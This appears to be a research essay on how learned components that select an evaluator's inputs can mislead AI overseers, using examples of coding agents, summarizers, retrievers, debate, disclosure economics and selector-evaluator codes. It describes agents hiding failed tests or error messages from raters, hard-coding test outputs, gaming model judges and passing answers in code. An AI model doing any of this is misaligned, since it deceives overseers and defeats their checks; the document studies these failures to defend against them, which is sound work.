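# Optimization pressure on an overseer's inputs: when a learned component chooses what the evaluator sees

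## What it means to optimize an evaluator's inputs

People who oversee AI systems rarely read everything those systems do. A coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own, can produce thousands of lines of log for one small repair, and a research assistant may open fifty web pages to write a paragraph. The overseer, who may be a person or another model, reads part of that material and gives a verdict, which may be an approval or rejection, a score, or a preference between two answers. The component that selects what the overseer reads may be a search tool, a model that writes summaries, a feed's ranking algorithm, or a pair of opponents in a debate, where two agents with opposed rewards choose what a judge sees. If that component learns, its developers may train it, on purpose or by accident, on the verdicts that follow. It can then get a better verdict by changing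 what the overseer reads, while the work under review stays the same.

The full record *x* is all the material about one case: the task, the answer or actions, the logs, the sources, and the test results. The policy is the model whose answers or actions are being evaluated. The selector *S* takes the record and returns the view *S(x)*, the material the evaluator sees. The evaluator *V* (also called the overseer or, in debates, the judge) reads the view and returns the verdict *V(S(x))*. The ground truth *y* is the fact that the verdict should track, such as whether the code works. An evaluator is needed because *y* usually can't be observed easily at the time.

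### Two ways to raise the same score

Suppose a coding agent writes a function and runs ten tests on it. Six pass and four fail, and the function returns the right result for 60 percent of the inputs that customers will send. The evaluator sees three of the ten results and approves the function if all three passed. If the three are chosen at random, the chance of approval is (6 × 5 × 4)/(10 × 9 × 8), or one in six.

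The policy can raise the chance of approval by adding four special cases to the code, each returning the expected output for one failing test. All ten tests now pass, so any three results lead to approval, but customers still get the right result 60 percent of the time. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists such hard-coded solutions among the known failures of language models.

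Alternatively, the code stays as it was, and the selector picks three of the six passes. Approval is again certain and customers are no better off, but this time every result the reviewer sees is true. In the previous case, a reviewer who read the code would notice four odd special cases. Here, the reviewer could study the three chosen results and find nothing wrong with them, because the evidence against the function is among the seven results the selector left out.

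### Feedback, reward hacking, best-of-n and retrieval

Four pieces of machine-learning practice come up throughout this subject.

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that outputs with a higher numerical reward become more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps for when the reward comes from human feedback: train a language model to follow requests, collect people's choices between answers and fit a reward model that predicts those choices, then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. Because the reward model only approximates what people want, most implementations also penalize the language model for drifting far from where it started. Many teams replace the human choices with another model's judgments, called AI feedback.

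Reward hacking is scoring well on the reward signal while failing at the task the signal was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops working once people or machines optimize it hard. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a production system in which an automatic prompt revision raised the rate at which a model judge accepted the system's rationales from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The revision had copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision in identifying defects had not changed.

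Best-of-*n* selection needs no training. A program draws *n* candidates, which can be answers or views, scores each one and keeps the highest-scoring. In the example with ten tests, a selector that draws *n* random views of three tests each and keeps the one the evaluator scores highest wins approval with probability 1 − (5/6)^*n*, which is 17 percent for one view, 52 percent for four and 95 percent for sixteen. Here *n* measures the selection pressure, which is how strongly the choice of view is optimized.

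Adding candidates can improve the selected output up to a point and then make it worse. Wahi calculates this exactly for a toy system with five possible outputs, including a poor one that appears once in 200 draws and gets the scorer's top mark. True quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises from 0.31 with a single draw to about 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 as *n* reaches the thousands and the poor output is selected nearly every time. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Whether or Where?* that this happens because best-of-n searches for the scorer's maximum. With 64 candidates, about half of the selected outputs come from the top one percent of scores, which ordinary accuracy figures barely reflect. They also looked for such reversals in real pools of answers, with several reward models and up to 32 candidates per prompt, and found them rare and confined to code generation. So a flawed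 scorer does not necessarily make quality collapse, at least with up to 32 candidates and when the candidates are answers.

Finally, retrieval is a search step that runs before a language model answers. A program searches a collection for passages that seem relevant to the question and adds them to the text the model reads. A common method turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The retriever is a selector whenever the model that reads the passages gives a verdict.

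### How much depends on the view

What a model judge sees can affect its accuracy more than which model is used as the judge. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) held the judge, prompt and scoring fixed and varied only what the judge could read. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not answer the question. A judge that saw only this reply found no error in three runs. When it was also shown the passages, it pointed out that the first one gave a price range. On a benchmark of claims with known labels, three judges whose prices differed more than tenfold scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source text and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, where 0.5 is chance.

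Showing the judge only part of the source did little damage in these experiments. With the most relevant 11 percent, the judge still found 98 percent of the errors it found with the full source. However, a plausible but wrong document of the same length raised the number of false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9. Kumar and colleagues chose these views by hand-set rules, so the figures show how much verdicts can change with the view, but not how much they would change if a search optimized the view against the judge.

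Theorists had described parts of the problem earlier. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes an agent that rewrites its reward function from one that corrupts the information the function receives. In the paper's toy world, an agent earns reward for diamonds in a goal area, and it can in effect tape small pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens. The agent has some reason to leave the lens alone, because it relies on the same camera to choose its actions. Everitt and colleagues point out that this reason disappears when the agent and the reward function have separate observations. A selector is ordinarily in this position, because it reads all of *x* and passes on only *S(x)*.

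*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses the notation closest to this report's. In its setup, a human rater sees observations of what an agent did, forms a belief about what happened, and rewards the agent according to that belief. Training on this feedback favours whatever looks best to the rater. In the paper's example, an agent has two pieces of graphics software to install and can send error messages where nobody will read them. A log with no error message may mean that the agent never tried the second installation, or that the installation failed and the agent hid the failure. If the rater underestimates the chance of a hidden failure, training teaches the agent to hide failures.

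A general version of this result has been proved for the case where the state determines the observation. Suppose one policy is optimal according to the rater's feedback but not in truth, and another is optimal in truth but not according to the feedback. Compared with the second policy, the first must look better while making the rater overestimate it more, give up real performance to correct an underestimate, or both.

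Evaluators differ in how much weight they give to hidden failures. A naive evaluator treats a view as a random or complete sample of the record, while a sceptical one allows for how the view was chosen and what may be missing. Too much scepticism also causes problems. In the model of Lang and colleagues, when the rater distrusts short logs too much, the agent learns to print long ones that the rater does not want to read. A rater who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would make no systematic error, but Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic. Their model also has no separate selector, so the agent changes the view only by acting on the world, whereas a retriever or summarizer can change it after the work is finished.

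### Where the pressure on a selector comes from

Some selectors are trained only on relevance. *CarryOn* (2026) describes one that decides which earlier steps of a long task an agent should keep in its context. Its training examples are blocks of past text, labeled positive if the agent later cited or used them. The developers freeze the selector after training. The loss includes no verdict on any particular view, but verdicts on whole runs still affect the labels, because the labels come only from runs judged successful. If the evaluator under study judged those runs, its errors would already be in the labels.

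A selector can also learn from how well the reader performs with the material it selects. *MemComposer* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to choose and order notes from past tasks for a customer-service agent that itself never changes. The agent attempts the task several times with each candidate set of notes, and its success rate becomes the selector's reward. With one such agent, average success was 44.4 percent using the notes most similar to the task and 50.8 percent using the trained selector, which also chose notes lower in the similarity ranking. Order mattered too. With a second agent, the selector's ordering beat other orderings of the same notes by about six percentage points. The reward here was success at the task, so the optimization pressure helped the user. If the reward were a judge's approval instead, the same procedure would optimize what a frozen evaluator sees,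 where "frozen" means that nobody updates the evaluator while the selector or the policy trains against it.

*MEMENTO* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily an evaluator's verdict can end up training a component that selects information. Its agent answers questions about whole books while holding only a small part of the text at a time, and only its own notes survive each reset. A model judge grades the final answer, and that grade rewards every step of the run, including the choice of notes. Reward hacking against the judge was frequent in early runs. Zhang and colleagues responded by screening answers for hedging, ambiguity, odd symbols and excessive length before grading, and by using a different judge for the reported results. The notes inform the agent but never reach the judge. In OpenAI's WebGPT, an early system, the chosen material did reach the evaluators, because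 the model collected quotations for the people grading its answers.

Optimization pressure can come from people who have no access to the system and only write documents. In corpus poisoning, someone plants text in a searchable collection so that a retriever will return it and it will sway the reader. This can happen even if the retriever was never trained on the evaluator's verdicts, because the person who writes the text does the optimizing. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption* (2026) trains a model to answer from contaminated search results without adopting the planted claims. Its search tool returns the same fixed text whatever the query, so the training makes the reader more resistant but doesn't change the retriever.

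An evaluator's past verdicts can also determine what it sees later, as in a feed that ranks posts by earlier clicks. Such a loop may run for months without anyone training a selector in the formal sense. Lang and colleagues mention recommenders as a case of partial observation, since users give no feedback on items they were never shown. Without that feedback, a low estimate for an item can persist uncorrected.

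### Pressure without intent

Optimizing an evaluator's inputs doesn't require a component that intends to deceive. In best-of-*n* selection, the candidates can come from a random sampler that has no information about the evaluator, and the last step only picks the highest of *n* scores. The selection still favors whatever the evaluator overrates. Wahi argues that in optimization generally, keeping the outputs that score well is enough to concentrate them around a scoring flaw, even if nothing in the system represents the flaw. Training does this over thousands of small updates.

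Optimization pressure may degrade what an evaluator sees even when it isn't aimed at the evaluator. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) studies chain-of-thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers and that a second model may monitor for signs of trouble. Training shapes this text to produce answers with a high reward. Preserving a distinction that matters only to the monitor doesn't increase the reward, so training doesn't favor preserving it. The paper lists compression of the reasoning as one of the things that degraded monitoring in its test models. Its remedy is to train the reasoning to stay informative without using feedback from any monitor, so that the model does not learn to evade a particular one.

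Someone who checks an arrangement for bad intentions may therefore find none even when the evaluator's verdicts are badly wrong. Tracing the source of each component's training signal works whether or not there is any bad intent.

### Four questions, and a pipeline to try them on

Four questions do most of that tracing. They apply to every stage between the work and the verdict:

1. What does this stage leave out?
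2. What signal shapes its choices?
3. Does that signal pass through the verdict?
4. Can the evaluator see what the stage left out?

In an invented example, a company's billing program prints wrong invoices on 29 February. A coding agent changes the code to fix this and leaves a record of 400 events: commands, outputs, edits, test runs and documentation pages it opened. In the last test run, one leap-year test still fails. A retriever picks the 20 events most similar to the fault report, and a summarizer condenses them into 200 words. A model judge reads the fault report, the changed code and the summary, then gives a score. If the score is above a threshold, the change goes live. The ground truth is whether customers get correct invoices next February.

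The company's engineers made choices that sound reasonable. They train the coding agent on the judge's score. They first trained the retriever on relevance labels, and now retrain it every month on the events the judge cited when approving a change. The summarizer writes eight drafts and sends on the one the judge scores highest, because the engineers expect a muddled summary to score low. They trained the judge on reviews by people who had run the code, and they have not changed it since.

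| Stage | What it leaves out | What shapes it | Through the verdict? | Can the judge see the omission? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Tests it never ran, errors it never logged | The judge's score | Yes | No |
| Retriever | 380 of 400 events | Relevance labels, then events cited in approvals | Not at first; yes after the first monthly retraining | No |
| Summarizer | Whatever does not fit in 200 words | The highest judge score among eight drafts | Yes, in every case | No, since the 20 events stop here |
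| Judge | How the code behaves when it runs | Old human reviews | No | It has no way to open the log |

The summarizer may do the most harm of any component in the table, though it looks the mildest. Suppose the failed test is among the 20 events, each draft omits it by accident one time in ten, the drafts are independent, and the judge always prefers a draft without it. If the judge picks from eight drafts, the chosen one omits the failure 57 percent of the time (1 − 0.9^8), compared with 10 percent for a single draft. This can happen even if every sentence in every draft is accurate. If the retriever has already dropped the failed test because its wording did not resemble the fault report, all eight drafts omit it and nothing later in the pipeline can restore it.

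Outsiders can also influence the evaluator's inputs. The record includes the documentation pages that the agent opened, and anyone who can edit one of those pages can word it to resemble a common fault report and claim that a certain repair is safe. The second question should therefore cover the people who write the text as well as the process that trained the component.

An obvious repair is to let the judge open the log and run the tests. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues for such judges because a judge cannot infer workspace files and execution results from the text it is given. This would help here, since one test run exposes the fault, but the summary could still mislead the judge. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) used five sets of tasks to test judges that gather their own evidence, giving them hints that pointed towards success or failure. It found that these judges collect the right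 evidence and then reinterpret it to fit the hint. A summary that opens with "fault repaired" is such a hint, and the selection among eight drafts favours it.

An easier change is to keep the eight drafts but stop using the judge to choose among them. If a simple program picks the draft that mentions the most failed tests, the failure is left out only when all eight drafts omit it, which under the same assumptions happens once in a hundred million cases. The amount of search is the same, but the judge's verdict no longer guides it.

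## Calculating how far selected true evidence can mislead

In the invoice example, a summary could hide a failed test even though every sentence was accurate. In a simpler case with only two possible answers, we can calculate exactly how far a selector can mislead an evaluator without showing anything false.

### Three reports out of twenty

An evaluator must choose between two answers, A and B, and initially considers them equally likely to be correct. The full record holds 20 independent reports, each of which names one of the answers and is correct with probability 0.7. The evaluator has time to read only three. The selector reads all 20 and, to get a verdict of B, shows three reports for B whenever the record contains that many. It never alters a report.

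Suppose that A is true. Each report is then wrong with probability 0.3, so the record contains six reports for B on average. The selector lacks three reports for B only if the record contains zero, one or two. These cases have probabilities 0.0008, 0.0068 and 0.0278, which add up to about 0.035. In the remaining 96.5 percent of cases, the selector can show three real reports for the false answer.

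A naive evaluator treats these as three random reports, which would all name B with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 if B were true and 0.3³ = 0.027 if A were true. The likelihood ratio, the factor by which evidence multiplies the odds, is 0.343/0.027, or about 12.7. Starting from even odds, the evaluator ends up 93 percent sure of B.

A sceptical evaluator who knows that the selector argues for B whatever the truth is will ask how often a record of 20 contains at least three reports for B. If B is true this is practically certain, and if A is true it happens 96.5 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/0.965, or about 1.04, and belief in B rises from 50 to 50.9 percent. (If the evaluator knew that the selector always argued for the *false* answer, it could just choose the other one.)

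So the sceptic is hardly misled, but it also learns hardly anything. If it has to choose, it still picks B, and it is right 51.8 percent of the time over many cases in which A and B are true equally often. Unlike the naive evaluator, it knows how weak its evidence is, which matters if it can ask for more evidence or decline to decide. By comparison, the majority of three reports chosen at random is right 78.4 percent of the time (0.343 + 3 × 0.49 × 0.3), and the majority of all 20, with a coin flip for ties, is right 96.7 percent of the time.

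Much of the selector's ability to mislead comes from the size of the record. In the table, the evaluator always sees three reports, and only the number the selector can choose from changes.

| Reports in the record | Chance that three favour the false answer | Naive belief in B after seeing three | Sceptical belief in B after seeing three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 92.7% | 83.7% |
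| 10 | 61.7% | 92.7% | 61.8% |
| 20 | 96.5% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| 40 | 99.99% | 92.7% | 50.0% |

More accurate reports help less than one might expect. If each report is correct with probability 0.9, a selector with 20 reports can find three that support the false answer only 32 percent of the time. When it does, the naive evaluator assigns that answer a probability of 99.9 percent. With 100 reports, the selector can find three 99.8 percent of the time.

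A sceptic can learn a lot when a selector runs out of reports for the answer it favours. Suppose the selector favours B and has to fill all three places, but the record of 20 contains only two reports for B. It then shows two reports for B and one for A, and a naive evaluator gives B a probability of 70 percent. The sceptic reasons that the selector would have shown a third report for B if there had been one, so the other 18 reports must all favour A. That puts the sceptic's odds at about 770,000 to 1 for A.

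### Unravelling

Economists have studied this kind of inference since around 1980, mostly in cases where a seller knows more about a product than buyers do. Under certain assumptions, the buyers' inference forces the seller to disclose everything, a result known as unravelling.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses a box of apples to explain why sellers who cannot lie end up disclosing what they know. Buyers know that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller can state the number, state a minimum or say nothing, but cannot lie. Suppose all numbers are equally likely and every seller initially says nothing. Buyers then pay for 50 apples, the average, so every seller with more than 50 would do better to say so. Once those sellers speak, buyers infer that a silent seller has 50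 or fewer, and they pay for 25. Sellers with 26 to 50 now have a reason to speak, which lowers the price of a silent seller's box to that of 12.5 apples, then 6, then 3, and so on until only the seller of an empty box has nothing to gain by speaking. Buyers likewise read "at least six" as exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have said seven.

Grossman's general proof doesn't need the successive rounds. If sellers of different quality made the same statement, buyers would pay them all the same price, and the best seller could get more by revealing the truth. That seller would therefore leave the group, so no such group can last. This works even if buyers have no experience with the seller, as long as they think through what a seller with better goods would have said.

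*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) gives a version closer to the 20 reports. A salesman has *N* pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but may not misreport them. The buyer hears the salesman's report and then decides how much to buy. In every equilibrium in which the buyer takes each report seriously and draws consistent conclusions from it, the salesman reveals everything relevant to the purchase. The buyer shows "extreme skepticism", assuming that whatever the salesman withholds is as bad as possible.

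Milgrom acknowledges that this result depends on substantial assumptions. The buyer must be able to check both the facts and the salesman's claim to have reported everything. The result has other requirements, and each can fail in an ordinary review.

One condition is that the buyer has time for all the evidence. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only *k* of the *N* observations. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the *k* most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one reported. This is the 20-report example, with *N* = 20 and *k* = 3. The buyer can learn more if the observations are finely graded. If the reports were scores from 0 to 100 and the best three were 71, 68 and 66, the buyer would know that the other 17 were no higher than 66. If each report just names B, the buyer can't infer any such limit on the rest.

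Disclosure also has to take little effort. Grossman mentions a doctor who could explain a contribution to the study of ulcers only by giving the patient years of medical training. The doctor could simply say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", but nobody can verify that. Grossman suggests a warranty for such cases. A lawyer who can't prove their skill can charge $1,000 for a lost case and $10,000 for a won one, and a client can treat a lawyer's refusal of such terms as evidence of less skill. A warranty only works if both sides can eventually observe the outcome, and overseers often have to give a verdict long before that.

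The argument also relies on a buyer who responds to small differences in quality. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, show that unravelling can fail when the receiver has only a few possible actions, such as accepting or rejecting. Suppose an item's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the evaluator approves it if its expected quality is at least 60. If every sender disclosed the exact quality, 40 percent of items would pass. But every sender whose item has quality 20 or more can truthfully say "at least 20". The average quality in this group is 60, so the evaluator approves them all. As a result, 80 percent of items pass, and half of those are below the standard. A sender whose item has quality 90 gains nothing by disclosing the exact figure, because the item passes either way.

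The evaluator in this example makes no mistake in its probabilities, since it knows that the group runs from 20 to 100 and calculates the average correctly. Titova and Zhang also show that full disclosure remains an equilibrium in their model. If the evaluator read "at least 20" as exactly 20 and rejected it, senders with good items would have to say more. An evaluator that gives pass-or-fail verdicts therefore needs a firm rule about vague evidence as well as correct calculations.

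### Letting the other side select too

Courts deal with selective evidence by letting both sides present it. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines the common belief that such competition brings out everything relevant. It finds that a decision maker who reasons strategically, and who knows both the relevant variables and what the parties want, may not need competition. For a decision maker without these advantages, competition is not generally enough, but if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, it can replace some of the missing knowledge and sophistication. Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the central condition as a requirement that, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known.

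Two opposed selectors meet that condition in the 20-report example, since one wants A and the other wants B. Machine learning researchers train opposed selectors for the same reason. But the limit on how many reports each may show matters a great deal. Suppose each side shows as many reports for its own answer as it can, up to a limit, and the evaluator sides with whichever shows more, flipping a coin for ties.

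When each side shows three reports, the evaluator usually sees three for each answer. It is right 51.8 percent of the time, the same as the sceptic who faced a single selector, though it is no longer confident in the false answer. With six reports from each side, it is right 70.8 percent of the time, still less often than the majority of three random reports. It does better than that majority only when each side can show seven, which means reading as many as 14 reports, and it is then right 80.4 percent of the time. With ten from each side, it is right 96.7 percent of the time, the same as a majority of the full record, because the two sides can tie only if the record is evenly split.

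Having two opposing sides present evidence protects even an evaluator that can only count the pieces, if each side has room to keep presenting until the other runs out. With less room, both sides show their best evidence, and the evaluator can't tell which has more left to show.

### Choosing which evidence will exist

So far, the selector has chosen from a fixed record. A party can also influence a verdict by choosing which investigation to carry out, even if it must then report the full result. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both start out believing that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and values both equally, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. He decides whom to subpoena, which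 forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert, but the law requires him to report the results.

The judge never convicts without an investigation, and she convicts 30 percent of the time if the investigation settles the matter completely. The prosecutor does best with a deliberately less precise investigation. It always indicates guilt when the defendant is guilty. When the defendant is innocent, it indicates innocence with probability 4/7 and guilt with probability 3/7.

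Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The prosecutor designs an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 of them and for 30 of the 70 innocent defendants. A judge who sees that result believes the defendant is guilty with probability one half, and she convicts because the model resolves ties in the prosecutor's favour. She convicts 60 people, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

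She convicts the 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent people, so her verdicts are right in 70 cases out of 100. She would also have been right in 70 if she had ignored the investigation and acquitted everybody, so only the prosecutor has benefited from it.

The prosecutor's advantage is limited because, if the judge updates correctly, her average belief after the investigation must equal her belief before it. In this example, the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which matches her starting belief. If she starts at probability *p* and convicts only when her belief reaches a higher threshold *t*, the probability of conviction can't exceed *p*/*t*, since otherwise the average would be above *p*. With *p* = 0.3 and *t* = 0.5, the limit is 60 percent. If she demanded 90 percent certainty, the prosecutor could secure convictions in at most a third of cases, and at most one in ten convictions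 would be wrong.

The same limit protects a correct sceptic in the 20-report example. When its belief in B reaches 92.7 percent, A can be the true answer in at most 7.3 percent of cases. Starting from even odds, no method of selection can therefore make a correct sceptic that sure of B in more than 7.9 percent of the cases where A is true. The naive evaluator becomes that sure in 96.5 percent of them.

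Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge can see which investigation the prosecutor chose. Escudé (2024), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, drops that assumption. The sender investigates in private and then reports, subject to limits on what it can misstate. Provided the sender can prove something that improves its case, the receiver learns everything the sender found. The sender can still influence the verdict by choosing what not to find out. In this model the receiver does best when conclusive proof is the only claim that can be verified. The sender then gains nothing from a vague result, so it investigates fully and reveals what it finds. For the prosecutor, that would mean convicting only the 30 guilty defendants. A coding agent that decides which tests to run has a similar choice, and it has less to gain from choosing easy tests if the reviewer accepts only a specified test that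 settles the matter.

### When nobody knows how much evidence there is

The sceptic in the 20-report example knew how many reports there were. Suppose instead that it thinks the record is equally likely to contain three reports or 20, and it sees three for B. If B is true, the chance of seeing this is the average of 0.343 and 1, or 0.67. If A is true, it is the average of 0.027 and 0.965, or 0.50. The likelihood ratio is about 1.35, and the sceptic's belief in B comes to 57.5 percent.

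This puts a selector that really has only three reports at a disadvantage, because an evaluator who knew the size of the record would have been 92.7 percent sure of B. If the selector had 20 reports, that evaluator would have been only 50.9 percent sure, so a selector with 20 reports gains from being mistaken for one with fewer.

Gao (2023), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, finds that the same parties gain and lose in a much more general setting. The sender has a large dataset, can drop any observations and always wants the receiver to take a higher action. The receiver can verify that each observation is real but doesn't know how many the sender started with. Gao has in mind decisions such as drug approvals and merger cases, where it is easier to check that data are genuine than that they are complete.

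The sender's best strategy is to make its data look like a complete dataset from a better state of the world. Suppose 70 percent of results are favourable when a drug works well and 50 percent when it doesn't. A company whose drug doesn't work well has 1,000 results, half of them favourable. If it reports all 500 favourable results and only 214 of the others, about 70 percent of the 714 reported results are favourable, as they would be if the drug worked well. The only sign of the omission is that the dataset is smaller, which the receiver can notice only if it knows there should be 1,000 results.

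In Gao's equilibrium, senders with little data or a good product disclose everything and still suffer from the receiver's suspicion. Senders with a lot of data and a poor product benefit by imitating them. This imitation increases with the receiver's uncertainty about how much data the sender has, and the outcome approaches full disclosure as that uncertainty disappears. Gao traces the idea to 1985 work by the economist Ronald Dye, in which a sender may or may not hold a single piece of evidence. A sender with bad evidence stays silent and passes for one with none.

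Hidden evidence can also come from experiments that the receiver never hears about. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026), the sender, like the prosecutor, publicly commits to one experiment and must reveal its result. The sender may then run more experiments in private and disclose only the results it likes. The receiver doesn't know how many it can run. Dai and colleagues compare this to drug companies, which must report the trials they register in advance but have sometimes illegally concealed or delayed the results of later ones. They cite a count in which 40.9 percent of the 4,209 trials required to report results to the US drug regulator in 2018 and 2019 did so within the required year.

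Their main example has a good state and a bad state, and a receiver with three actions worth 0, 2 and 3 to the sender. The receiver takes the lowest action if the probability of the good state is below one third, the highest if it is above two thirds, and the middle one otherwise. Suppose the public experiment puts this probability at one half, which would give the sender 2. The sender can then run a private experiment that reveals the state, and publish the result only if it is good. If the receiver takes the public result at face value, this raises the sender's payoff to 3 in the good state and leaves it at 2 in the bad one. A receiver who suspects this will treat the absence of a second result as bad news, and will no longer trust the probability of one half from the public experiment.

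Dai and colleagues call a belief "non-credible" if the sender could gain by selectively revealing more once the receiver holds it. In settings like their example, if the sender's best public experiment produces a non-credible belief, then in some cases of uncertainty about the sender's capacity, the sender can't do as well as it would have by committing to a single experiment. The receiver's suspicion hurts the sender, who would like to promise not to run further experiments but can't.

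The original prosecutor doesn't have this problem. When his investigation points to guilt, the judge already convicts, so further work gains him nothing. When it points to innocence, she is certain the defendant is innocent, and no true evidence can change her mind. She therefore has no reason to suspect hidden experiments, and the prosecutor can still get his 60 percent conviction rate. A rule against secret investigations wouldn't help her, because the bias is in the public investigation.

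The sender's difficulty also disappears if the receiver knows exactly how many further experiments the sender can run. If the number is five, the sender can run five uninformative experiments and publish them all to prove it has hidden nothing. A known cap on the number of attempts can therefore partly replace a complete log.

### When scepticism protects the evaluator

A sceptical evaluator needs an accurate model of the selector, including which verdict the selector favours, how much material it had, and whether it could have produced more. An evaluator with only a rough model can still be badly misled. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 90 percent chance that its three reports are a random sample, and a 10 percent chance that a selector favouring B picked them from 20. Three reports for B then make it 77 percent sure of B, compared with 93 percent for a naive evaluator. If the selector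 actually picks the reports every time, the suspicious evaluator will be 77 percent sure of the false answer in 96.5 percent of the cases where A is true.

To reach the right verdict as well as avoid false confidence, the evaluator needs the decisive information to fit into its view. In the 20-report example, adding a count such as "14 for A, 6 for B" would be enough. If the evaluator can verify the count, perhaps through random audits, and assumes the worst when the selector leaves it out, the unravelling argument applies to the count. The selector can still pick the three examples, but they no longer matter. This works because the reports are independent and equally reliable, so the count contains everything in them that bears on the answer. A log of 400 events has no such one-line summary, and whoever decides what to count in it is also selecting what the evaluator sees.

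If the evaluator can't establish how much the selector held back, it can still raise its threshold for approval. This lowers the *p*/*t* limit on how often anyone can obtain a wrong approval, but it also means rejecting more good work. The limit applies only to an evaluator whose probabilities are right. A naive evaluator with a 90 percent threshold would still accept the three selected reports, since they bring its probability to 93 percent.

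The sceptics in these economic models work out what the selector would do and adjust for it, but a model judge doesn't necessarily do this. If its developers trained it on randomly chosen reports, it will have learned that three reports for B multiply the odds by 12.7, which was correct for those cases. If they then freeze the judge and train a selector against it, the judge will keep using 12.7 even though the correct figure has fallen to 1.04.

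## Detecting evidence that works as a code

Some programs that classify product reviews have two parts. A selector picks a few words from the review, and an evaluator that sees only those words decides whether the review is positive or negative. The chosen words are called a rationale because they are supposed to show people the reason for the verdict. Developers usually train the two parts together and reward both for correct verdicts.

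*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes how a selector can pass the answer to the evaluator in code. The selector reads the whole review, works out its class, and shows only a comma for one class or a period for the other. The evaluator learns what the two marks stand for and classifies every review correctly, although nearly every review contains both marks and neither is evidence of its class.

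*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) calls this failure degeneration. A selector can encode the class through position as well as punctuation, for example by showing the first word of a review for one class and the last word for the other. The paper also gives a real case in which a beer review complained that the drink "looks pretty gross" and resembled swamp water. A jointly trained system chose as its rationale a period followed by "looks", and the word "no" twice.

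Unlike the selectors in the previous section, this one has no incentive to cause a wrong verdict. But the evaluator now only repeats a decision the selector has already made, so it can't catch the selector's mistakes, and a person who reads the rationale learns nothing about the review.

### One pixel and 96 percent accuracy

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found an extreme case with L2X, an existing method that trains a selector and an evaluator together. They let the selector show the evaluator one pixel from each 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit. The evaluator named the right digit 96.0 percent of the time, compared with 97.8 percent for a model that saw the whole images.

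L2X belongs to a family of methods that maximize the average of

log *q*(*y* | *m*(*x*, *s*)) − λ*R*(*s*)

over the training records and the selector's choices. Here *x* is the full record, *y* is the correct label, and *s* lists the positions that the selector shows. The view *m*(*x*, *s*) is the record with every other position masked, and *q* is the probability that the evaluator gives to the correct label. *R*(*s*) is a penalty for showing more positions, and λ sets its weight. (L2X itself uses a fixed limit on the number of positions in place of the penalty.) Training adjusts both components to raise this one quantity, and nothing in it requires the contents of the shown positions to support the answer.

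Jethani and colleagues prove in Lemma 1 that the best solution never shows more than one position when the record fully determines the label, there are at least as many positions as classes, and the penalty rises with every position shown.

Suppose there are ten classes and a record has ten positions. The selector reads the record, works out the class, and opens position 3 for class 3, position 7 for class 7, and so on. The evaluator ignores the content and uses only which position is open. The evaluator is always right, so the first term of the objective is at its maximum. Opening two positions can't improve accuracy and incurs a larger penalty. A selector that opens at most one of ten positions can produce 11 different patterns, which is enough for ten classes. With 784 pixels there are 785 such patterns, and more than 307,000 if the selector may open up to two. Another lemma shows that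 the selector can use spare patterns to convey degrees of confidence when the label is uncertain.

A code can also be mixed in with relevant evidence. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting deaths among patients with chest pain. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, heart imaging is the most informative test. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can show the more useful image and leave out the troponin level, because the evaluator can infer the level from the type of image. In simulated data with a similar deciding variable, three jointly trained methods showed that variable in only 24 to 62 percent of cases, although it mattered in all of them. A person checking the selections that left it out would see relevant evidence but not the variable that determined which evidence was relevant.

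### Why a fresh evaluator learns the same code

Replacing the evaluator with a new one trained on the selected views does not expose a code, as Jethani and colleagues point out. The new evaluator receives the same views with the same labels, and an open third position still goes with class 3, so it learns the code from scratch. Its accuracy shows that the views predict the label, but not whether the prediction comes from their contents or from the selector's choice.

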